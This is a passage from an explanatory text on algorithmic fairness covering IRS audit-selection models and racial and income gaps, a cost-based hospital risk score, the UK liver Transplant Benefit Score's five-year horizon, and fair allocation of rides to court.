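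Black and colleagues imposed these constraints with the training method of Agarwal and colleagues, which adjusts the penalties over many rounds. The method worked on the training data. The model with demographic parity flagged 35 to 37 per cent of each income group as likely misreporters, and the model with equal true positive rates flagged at least 98 per cent of the misreporters in each group.

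But the IRS can audit only about one in 55 of the people such a model flags, and it picks those with the highest scores. The constraint controls how many people the model flags in each group, but not how those people rank across groups. If flagged people score around 0.99 in one group and around 0.9 in another, every audit goes to the first group.

When Black and colleagues applied the cut-off to new data, the model with demographic parity selected almost nobody for audit in the top four income groups, which began at about $47,000. The model with equal true positive rates selected 3.4 per cent of misreporters in the lowest income group and 0.9 per cent in the second highest.

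Constraining the models to equal true positive rates or equalised odds shifted some audits towards higher incomes but greatly reduced revenue. Under equalised odds, 86 per cent of audits found an error, but the average audit brought in only about $470, compared with $2,700 without the constraint. The constrained models' smaller training sample did not cause the drop, because an unconstrained classifier trained on a sample of that size brought in $3.19 billion.

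Adjusting the predictions after training didn't help either. This approach sets a separate threshold for each group and changes as few predictions as possible, so it mostly affects borderline cases and leaves the highest-scoring ones in place. Under either demographic parity or equal true positive rates, the IRS would have audited the same share of each income group as without a constraint.

The constraint that audit rates must not fall as income rises held because Black and colleagues applied it to the final list of audits. It cost only $50 million but achieved little. The classifier tended to select people in the fourth income group from the bottom, so the cheapest way to comply was to raise every higher group to the same audit rate. As a result, the top tenth by income were audited no more often than people earning around $20,000.

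### Who bears the fruitless audits

The regression's one clear disadvantage is that about 262,000 of its audits find nothing each year, compared with 39,000 for the unconstrained classifier. Most of these additional audits must fall on people with high incomes, since the regression mostly selects high earners. An honest high earner is therefore more likely to be audited than an honest low earner, which violates equalised odds.

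The audits also take longer. They cost the IRS about $440 each on average, against $70 for the classifier's, and probably take more of the taxpayer's time. But high earners can more easily pay an accountant and are less likely to need a refund to cover rent. The IRS collects about $32,000 more for each additional fruitless audit, so the trade-off seems reasonable unless one thinks bothering honest people is very bad.

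### Return on investment

The regression's advantage depends on fixing the number of audits. But the IRS has a budget in dollars, and audits differ in cost. It conducts most audits of low earners by mail, asking them to prove that they qualify for a tax credit, while it more often audits high earners in person. Black and colleagues estimate that auditing someone in the top tenth of earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

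In the small example, suppose a low-income audit costs $25 and an audit of someone who may owe $40,000 costs $1,000. The first returns $1,900 on average, or $76 per dollar spent, and the second returns $20,000, or $20 per dollar. With only $2,500 to spend, an agency that predicts amounts correctly still gets the most revenue by auditing the low-income group.

The multiplier method from the loan example describes the same effect. A fixed budget is a constraint, and its multiplier μ determines how heavily the agency counts each dollar of cost. An audit is worthwhile if

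expected revenue − μ × cost > 0.

If the agency had as much money as it could use, it would set μ at 1 and do both kinds of audit. As the budget shrinks, μ rises, and once μ passes 20, the agency stops auditing the high earners in the example. So Congress can change who gets audited by cutting the budget, even if no one at the IRS changes the model or its target.

Black and colleagues repeated their comparison with a budget of $125 million, about what they estimate the IRS spent on audits each year. When they ranked taxpayers by predicted revenue per dollar of cost, almost all audits went to people with low incomes, whichever model they used. With the regression, 35 per cent of the audits found nothing, so most of the fruitless audits now fell on poorer taxpayers. When they instead audited the people with the largest predicted amounts until the money ran out, the regression's choices raised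 $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the classifier's.

Ranking by return per dollar brought in an estimated $21.1 billion, twice what the regression raised with four times the budget. That figure is probably too high. The cost estimates come from ordinary audits, many of them by post, but the estimates of tax owed come from line-by-line examinations, and a letter is unlikely to find everything they do. Postal audits also look productive because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits of one tax credit in which up to 75 per cent of the taxpayers counted as non-compliant because they didn't reply, replied inadequately or never received the letter.

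### Measuring a racial gap without recording race

The credit in that study was the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and moderate incomes. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. The EITC is also central to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The paper analyzes about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014.

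The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and immediate neighbourhood. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that names and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race, this probability is proportional to

P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black).

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first averages audit rates, weighting each taxpayer by the probability of being Black. The second fits a straight line to audits against that probability and takes its slope.

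Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations, one 80 per cent Black and the other 20 per cent. The IRS audits 2.3 per cent of Black residents and 1.3 per cent of others in the first, and 2.0 and 1.0 per cent in the second. The true gap across both neighbourhoods is 1.18 percentage points. A researcher who knows only each neighbourhood's racial make-up and overall audit rate, 2.1 and 1.2 per cent, gets 0.54 points from the weighted averages and 1.5 from the slope. The weighted averages understate the gap because they give everyone in a neighbourhood the same audit risk, whatever their race, while the slope overstates it because it counts the whole difference between the neighbourhoods as an effect of race.

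The true gap lies between the two estimates when both errors run in these directions. Elzayn and colleagues checked this against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Their two national estimates of the gap are 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

### Race-blind selection with a skewed target

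Deliberate discrimination is unlikely to explain the gap, because the IRS selects most EITC audits by computer and race is not an input. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but that does not fully explain the gap either. Among people who claimed it, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 per cent of others, by the lower of the two estimates. Even among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, it audited Black taxpayers more often.

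Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap to the choice of target. The main program for selecting EITC audits targets overclaimed refundable credits rather than unpaid tax in general. To measure the effect of this choice, they simulated other selection rules on the randomly audited returns, keeping the overall audit rate of EITC claimants at 1.45 per cent.

| Rule for choosing EITC audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
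|---|---|---|
| IRS selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The two targets pick out different mistakes. Credits often depend on children, and the rules about who may claim a child are complicated. Auditors found that 27 per cent of Black EITC claimants had wrongly claimed at least one dependent, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants. These errors are limited in size because the largest possible EITC in 2014 was $6,143. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

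Here the value-of-information test would probably have detected the problem. If total underpayment is the essential feature, two claimants who owe the same amount should be equally worth auditing. An agency that looks for overclaimed credits would still benefit from knowing the claimants' race, because race helps predict how much of the debt comes from credits. However, someone who thinks wrongly claiming a benefit is worse than hiding income could declare overclaimed credits essential, and the present target would then pass the test. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to give credits this priority.

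Changing the target doesn't equalise audit rates. If the IRS chose audits by predicted total underpayment, it would audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Imperfect prediction also exaggerates the gap in both directions, since for either target the gap is wider with predicted amounts than with actual ones. For credits, one possible reason is that the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name, which makes it harder to confirm a claim.

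A constraint on audit rates by race would address the gap directly, but the IRS would have to use its estimates of race to choose whom to audit. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman in May 2023 that the agency would not do this. A new target would require information about race only to check the results afterwards.

Switching from predicted overclaims to predicted total underpayment would require more money. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The switch would increase the share of audits with substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent, raising the average cost from about $33 to $345. The average underpayment found would rise from $5,952 to $10,164, which is well worth the extra $312. But the old target returns more per dollar spent, $178 against $29.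 An agency short of auditors therefore has the same reason to prefer auditing poor taxpayers as in the study of income.

### What the IRS changed

In his letter, Werfel acknowledged that the IRS might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest, and mentioned broader tax issues as a possible new target. In a second letter, in September 2023, the IRS (2023) announced a large reduction in postal audits of refundable credits. The agency had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it promised to test two alternative ways of selecting EITC audits.

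Doing fewer EITC audits narrows the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers, even without a better way of choosing whom to audit. If the IRS had randomly dropped half of these audits in 2014, the gap among EITC claimants would have shrunk from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to be audited as non-Black claimants.

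The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, found further problems in the selection system. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS also judged the system mainly by how few audits found nothing, and it counted an unanswered letter as a successful audit. Using these results to plan new audits could lead the agency to select people because they tend not to reply, and IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. In mid-2026 GAO still listed all six as open, although its latest progress notes dated from January 2025.

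The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, examined the reforms a year after GAO. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) confirms that EITC audits fell significantly and that a new scoring model had largely replaced the old one. One of the two pilots uses machine learning to predict who is ineligible for refundable credits, so it keeps the old target and tries to predict it more accurately. The other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim credits, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues suggest.

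TIGTA also found that the IRS had not defined what would count as success in reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. In 2022 the Treasury had also constrained audits by income, telling the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. By May 2025 the IRS had not decided how to calculate the rates needed to check compliance.

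The IRS expected preliminary results from the business-expense pilot in June 2025 and results from the other pilot about a year after it began. Neither appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the racial gap among EITC claimants has narrowed. The income gap persists in some form. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers and that middle earners are the least likely to be audited.

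Conditions have become less favourable to changing the target. The IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The share of refundable credits paid out improperly rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Fewer auditors and more improper payments give the IRS a stronger incentive to return to cheap postal audits of people who claim credits.

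## Health care: choosing what to predict and what to count

American hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but they used a race-blind score that predicted which patients would cost the most. The score passed over sick Black patients for much the same reason that the IRS audited Black taxpayers so often, which is that its developers had chosen a convenient target variable. Britain's system for allocating donated livers has a different flaw. It predicts how much longer a transplant would help someone live, which is close to what doctors care about, but it counts only the first five years.

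### A score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

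At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Medical measurements also showed more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

The target variable was total medical spending in the coming year. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher bills for emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poor patients may struggle to see a doctor even when they have insurance, because of transport, work or child care. Mistrust and doctors' biases may also contribute. In one experiment the paper cites, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

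### Calibrated for cost

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against costs, which the score was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Equalised odds would not have helped either if the auditor had defined it in terms of cost. Suppose each chronic condition costs $5,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $4,000 in a Black patient, and a programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000. If the predictions are perfect, the programme enrols every high-cost patient in both groups and nobody else, so calibration and equalised odds hold exactly. But a Black patient needs five chronic conditions to qualify, one more than a white patient.

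Stating equalised odds in terms of illness would expose the problem. But a hospital needs a measure of illness to check that constraint, and if it has one, it can train the score on that measure instead. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts its intended outcome. When a model fails this test, the developers should reconsider how they formulated the problem, regardless of the results of any fairness evaluation.

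The value-of-information test would also have revealed the flaw if someone had named illness as the essential feature. Even when we know how many conditions two patients have, knowing their race helps us predict which one will cost more. A repair like the one for COMPAS would add roughly $1,801 to each Black patient's predicted cost, but the hospital would then have to use race in its decisions, which it can avoid by predicting illness directly.

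### What demographic parity would have done

Demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment, so the score selected about 4.5 per cent of Black patients and 2.8 per cent of white patients. Equalising these rates without adding places would have meant selecting 3 per cent of each group and cutting the number of Black patients selected by a third. Under the four-fifths rule, the score would have appeared to discriminate against white patients, whose selection rate was 63 per cent of that for Black patients.

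Equal selection rates are the wrong standard here because Black patients in the sample were sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions on average compared with 1.2 for white patients. A regulator could require a higher selection rate for Black patients, but would have to measure illness to know how much higher. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) nevertheless gives equal selection rates as an example of a fairness measure, in a framework it illustrates with care-management programmes. By that measure, leaving out more sick Black patients would have made the cost-based score fairer.

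### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but different targets. One predicted total cost, and another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

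| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The patients selected this way still accounted for a large part of the hospital's spending, and for almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by predicting total cost. Avoidable cost matters because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it tends to increase spending on primary care.

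Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, the study's best-known figure. They calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly describes the increase as the effect of changing the target from cost to illness. The calculation used each patient's actual health during the year, which no model could have known in advance. It also moved places only from white patients to Black patients. A hospital that chose the sickest people would also enrol some sick white patients from below the threshold, so the Black share would be lower than 46.5 per cent.

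The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

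Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with the same scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. Doctors know things about their patients that the records omit, so some of their choices may have been better than they look here, but their review did not remove the need for a better target.

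### Illness that never reaches the record

A count of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for health, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) identifies poor care and barriers to access as causes of underdiagnosis in medical data. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 against 4.9), so they probably had fewer chances to be diagnosed.

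Suppose doctors record 90 per cent of white patients' conditions and 75 per cent of Black patients' conditions. The recorded averages at the enrolment threshold, 3.8 and 4.8, would then correspond to true averages of about 4.2 and 6.4. This underdiagnosis would strengthen the finding that the cost-based score was biased, but it would also weaken the repair. A model trained on recorded conditions would give the same score to a white patient with five conditions and a Black patient with six, since each would have an average of 4.5 recorded conditions. The model could be perfectly calibrated for recorded illness and still underestimate how ill Black patients are.

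Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, but they exist only for patients who have been tested. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies how to weigh accuracy against fairness in such cases, using an indicator that shows whose outcomes are missing. Medical records often lack such an indicator. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have been tested, and the record looks the same either way. As with re-arrest and crime, a hospital can't measure the error from the records alone. It could test a random sample of patients from both groups, much as the IRS examines random tax returns.

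Even with complete records, someone would have to decide what counts as need. A simple count of conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Choosing patients by that count also means assuming that the sickest gain most from extra care, although some may be too ill for better coordination to help, and others with a single badly managed condition might benefit greatly. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the health systems made this assumption to avoid the harder task of estimating how much the programme would help each patient. Britain's liver-offering scheme is an attempt to estimate benefit for each patient.

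### Counting five years of life

About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver transplant at any time, and 69 died waiting in a single year, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Until 2018, livers went first to a transplant centre in the donor's region, which usually gave them to its neediest patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, then replaced this with a national ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims: to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

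When a liver becomes available, the scheme calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most patients on the list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe its two parts. One statistical model predicts a patient's survival without a transplant, and another predicts survival with one. The difference between them is the expected benefit, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

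Both predictions stop after five years, because the designers had little longer-term data when they set up the scheme. The effect of this cutoff is easiest to see with two imaginary patients whose survival we know exactly.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 2 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 3 years |
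| Gain over a lifetime | 32 years | 13 years |

The older patient gets the liver because the score includes all of the difference in survival without a transplant but none of the 20-year difference in survival with one. Lengthening the horizon to ten years would not change the ranking, since both patients would still be alive then with a transplant. The younger patient would move ahead only if the horizon were longer than 16 years.

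A patient who could survive for five years without a transplant gains nothing under this measure, however miserable those years are. This is a particular problem for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults. Patients with liver disease have described repeated infections, itching that prevents sleep, and years of being too exhausted to work.

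The score could predict five-year survival perfectly at every age and still rank the two patients in the same order, so better predictions would not solve the problem. As with COMPAS, whether the objective passes the value-of-information test depends on which feature is treated as essential. It passes if that feature is five-year benefit but fails if it is lifetime benefit, because age helps predict how much of a patient's lifetime gain will fall within the first five years.

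### Longer waits and fewer deaths

Before the scheme began, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and the difference later grew to 156 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. Waiting times alone don't prove that the score is at fault, since younger patients may be less urgent or harder to match.

A 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Attia and colleagues report that the predicted benefit of a transplant rises with age, in a passage that seven patient charities quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Some older patients whose disease would be too mild for the waiting list have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically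 exclude younger patients?*, conclude that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant no matter how ill they are. They use the case to question whether health systems should rely on such predictions at all.

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. The evidence supports the claim that it saves lives. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Older patients received livers more often than before, but mortality also became similar across age groups.

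Someone who thinks patients of all ages should face the same risk of death might therefore consider the scheme fair, but those who count years of life lost or years of illness endured would probably disagree. Removing the five-year limit would create a new disadvantage for older patients, and age is a protected attribute for them too. If the score counted whole lifetimes, a 65-year-old would rarely rank ahead of a 30-year-old.

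A longer horizon would also be harder to measure. To estimate survival 20 years after a transplant, statisticians have to use data from patients who had surgery at least 20 years ago, when treatment was different. Survival without a transplant is a selective label, because nobody can observe how long transplant recipients would have lived without one. If doctors give livers to the sickest patients first, those who remain on the list are healthier than average, and a model that ignores this will overestimate survival without a transplant.

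### From benefit to need

NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score several times, and its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that it updated the statistical estimates in October 2022. The more fundamental question of what the score should count came up in a formal review in 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute and explained that the review would consider whether to keep or change the scheme.

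In its draft report, the review accepted much of the criticism, judging by the charity PSC Support's September 2025 response. That response, *NLOS*, supports the draft's recommendations that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, base priority on need, and consider quality of life. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's score.

Ranking patients by need instead of benefit would not by itself help younger patients. If need meant only the risk of death without a transplant, the 65-year-old in the example would still come first, with two years to live compared with the younger patient's three. Leaving age out of the prediction would make the two patients look more alike, but would hide a real difference in how soon they would die. PSC Support therefore accepts a needs-based score only if it includes other kinds of need. The draft also described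 the risk of death as an inadequate measure of need, but noted a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. A measure based on what patients or their doctors report could also favour those who describe their symptoms most forcefully.

Doctors' discretion has provided some relief in the meantime. The national ranking applies to livers from brain-dead donors, but transplant centres still allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can give these livers to patients whom the score disadvantages. It wants the arrangement to continue until a new scheme has proved fair.

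In November 2025, the agency's statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would begin. Ian Rowe, one of the two people he named to lead it, had co-written a critique of the score, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). In July 2026, the agency still publicly described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way it matches livers to patients.

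## Rides to court: asking people what the objective should be

Patients in Britain waited seven years after the liver scheme began for a formal review of what its score should count. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) propose asking people what the objective should be before choosing a policy. Stakeholders say how much of one outcome they would give up for another, and a computer finds the policy that best fits their answers. The weight on each outcome comes from a survey, whereas the mathematics department derived its weight on diversity from a choice of essential features.

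Their example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. Real programmes exist, and the public defender's office runs one in Minneapolis, according to Safety and Justice Challenge's *Hennepin County, MN*. Some Americans miss a court date because they can't get there, and missing one can lead to an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail.

### Who lives near the courthouse

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender of Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. They estimated each client's chance of attending without help, assumed that everyone given a ride would attend, and priced rides at $5 a mile in each direction. To get the most appearances from a fixed budget, the office would rank clients by

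(chance of attending with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride

and work down the list until the money ran out. This favours people who live near the courthouse, which Vietnamese clients tend not to do. With $50,000 a year, the office would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. In an earlier version of the paper, with 22,283 cases and a budget of $80,000, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) put the figures at $7.40 and $5.38.

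### Five ways to spend the budget

To study the trade-off, the researchers invented a population of 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, in which Black clients live farther from court. Everyone has a 75 per cent chance of attending without a ride, and the budget is $5 per person.

A smaller version with round numbers shows how the policies compare. Suppose there are 1,000 white clients, 1,000 Black clients and $10,000 to spend on rides. A ride costs $10 for 600 of the white clients and $20 for the other 400. It costs $10 for 200 of the Black clients and $30 for the other 800. On average, every four rides lead to one more court appearance.

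| Policy | Spending per white client | Spending per Black client | Rides (white, Black) | Additional appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | $8.00 | $2.00 | 700, 200 | 225 |
| Compromise | $6.00 | $4.00 | 600, 267 | 217 |
| Equal spending | $5.00 | $5.00 | 500, 300 | 200 |
| Equal false negative rates | $3.50 | $6.50 | 350, 350 | 175 |
| Random allocation | $3.50 | $6.50 | 250, 250 | 125 |

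A false negative here is a client who would attend only with a ride but doesn't get one. Since everybody is equally likely to need a ride, equalising false negative rates means giving both groups the same number of rides.

The first four policies are on the Pareto frontier, which shows the most appearances possible for each division of the money between the groups. They all give rides to the clients in each group who gain most per dollar. Random allocation divides the money the same way as the fourth policy but produces 50 fewer appearances, because it often pays for expensive rides when cheaper ones would do as much good. In the researchers' population, equal spending and equal false negative rates are also on the frontier. The earlier version of the paper also plots random allocation, which is below the frontier.

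Equal spending is therefore not wasteful in the way the causal constraints on college admissions were, since no other policy gets more appearances while spending as much on Black clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that equal spending can cause unexpected harm, because fewer people get rides and more are penalised for missing court. In the small example, the harm falls on white clients, who lose 200 rides, while Black clients gain 100. Whether that exchange is worthwhile is a question of values that can't be settled from the frontier.

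### Putting a price on inequality

The utility that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose has two parts:

U = E[value of outcomes] − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|.

The first part can account for more than court appearances. For instance, it can give extra weight to clients who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. The second part sums a penalty for unequal spending over all the groups that matter, which may overlap.

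With two groups of equal size, the penalty is proportional to the gap in spending between them. Let λ be the number of appearances that a policymaker would give up to narrow the gap by $1 per client. Starting from the policy with the most appearances, the office can first take money from white clients whose rides cost $20, which loses about 2.1 appearances for each dollar the gap narrows. Once the gap is down to $2, the office has to cancel $10 rides instead, and the loss rises to 8.3 appearances per dollar. A policymaker with λ below 2.1 therefore wants the most appearances, one with λ between 2.1 and 8.3 wants the compromise with a $2 gap, and one with λ above 8.3 wants equal spending.

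The penalty thus works like a constraint with an exception. With λ at 10, spending stays exactly equal even if fares or addresses change somewhat, and the office abandons equality only if closing the last dollar of the gap would mean losing more than ten appearances. Under the bank's fixed bonus for group B, by contrast, almost any change in the population shifted the approval rates.

A computer can find the best policy with linear programming, a standard method for problems in which the objective and all the limits are linear. The unknowns are each client's chances of getting a ride. The absolute value in the penalty isn't linear, but an extra variable w can replace it:

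- maximise additional appearances − λw;
- keep total cost within $10,000;
- keep the gap between −w and w.

Because a larger w lowers the objective, the computer makes w as small as the last condition allows, which is the size of the gap. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions, the calculation takes one or two seconds. If the utility could take any form, the problem would be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

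When the office can offer only one kind of help, the best policy sets a cut-off for each group, as in the college's admissions. With more options, simple rules become unreliable. In an example from the earlier version, the office has $1 per client, and each client has a 10 per cent chance of attending without help. A $1 bus voucher raises that chance to 30 per cent for a tenth of clients and 12 per cent for the rest. A $10 ride raises it to 60 per cent for the same tenth and 20 per cent for the rest. The voucher raises attendance more per dollar for every client, but average attendance is 13.8 per cent if everyone gets a voucher and 15 per cent if the office spends all its money on rides for the responsive tenth.

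### The case for judging by consequences

The philosophical argument for this approach comes from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) describes consequentialism's main rival, deontology, as limiting which policies one may choose, whatever their results. Fairness through unawareness is one such limit.

Demographic parity and equalised odds look more consequentialist because they are checked against results, but Card and Smith argue that they cover only the people the system decides about and only the immediate effects on them. Each criterion also makes one statistical relation the only thing of value. Equal spending on rides, for example, takes no account of how many people go to jail.

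The utility for rides improves on this, but it shares two of its limits. It counts only clients, although a parent's arrest also affects children, and it ignores what happens after the court date. Card and Smith also ask decision-makers to consider every option, including not using an automated system. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed appearances might be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail. No choice of λ would lead a computer to that policy, because it isn't one of the options it is given.

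### What Americans chose

The researchers described the invented population to 297 Americans and asked them to choose among five policies from the frontier. Most accepted fewer court appearances in exchange for more spending on Black clients. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the average choice was close to equal spending, but views varied widely within each party and within groups defined by sex or race.

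The earlier version reports a survey of 136 people with much the same pattern, except that it asked about the share of rides instead of the share of money. The average respondent in both parties gave about half of the rides to Black clients. But equal rides and equal spending are different policies when one group lives farther away. In the small example, equal rides means spending $6.50 per Black client, and equal spending means 300 rides for one group and 500 for the other. Respondents may have favoured equality in whichever quantity the question showed. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites related evidence that people favour different principles of distribution in the abstract than in concrete cases.

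We can also learn less about λ from the survey than it seems. Option B produced the most appearances and the next option, C, equalised spending, so nobody could choose a compromise between them. In the small example, equal spending gives up 25 appearances to close a gap of $6, so anyone with λ above about 4.2 would prefer it to the policy with the most appearances. Someone with λ at 5 would therefore choose equal spending in the survey, even though they would prefer the compromise.

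Other respondents wanted to spend more on Black clients than on white ones. No value of λ can represent this view, because spending past the point of equality reduces court appearances and reopens the gap. The designers would have to set a different target for the penalty or give more weight to Black clients' appearances.

With a sample of 297, sampling error on a percentage is at most about 6 points, which is small enough to show that most people would trade some efficiency for equality. Estimates for particular groups are much less reliable. If the sample mirrored the adult population, it included fewer than 40 Black respondents, and a percentage based on 40 people can easily be off by 15 points. The respondents matched American adults in age, sex and ethnicity, but they were members of an online panel answering a hypothetical question, and few of them are likely to have needed a ride to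 court.

### When people prefer accuracy

A newer survey seems to point the other way. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about automated systems in four settings. About 100 people answered each question. When they had to choose between accuracy and less bias, 80 per cent chose accuracy in prison sentencing, 78 per cent in medical insurance, 75 per cent in mortgages and 68 per cent in hiring. In sentencing, 45 per cent picked the most biased option.

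The wording probably explains part of the difference. In the hiring version, the most accurate system "strongly favors brunettes" and is otherwise correct, while the unbiased system gives "highly incorrect" results. Hair colour doesn't bring a history of discrimination to mind as race does, and a highly incorrect system sounds useless to everyone. Bosri and colleagues chose "favors" over a more negative word so that respondents would feel less pressure to give a respectable answer, and they note that other wordings might change the results. Their participants also tended to see unfair outcomes as inaccurate, so some may have chosen the accurate system because they thought it was fair.

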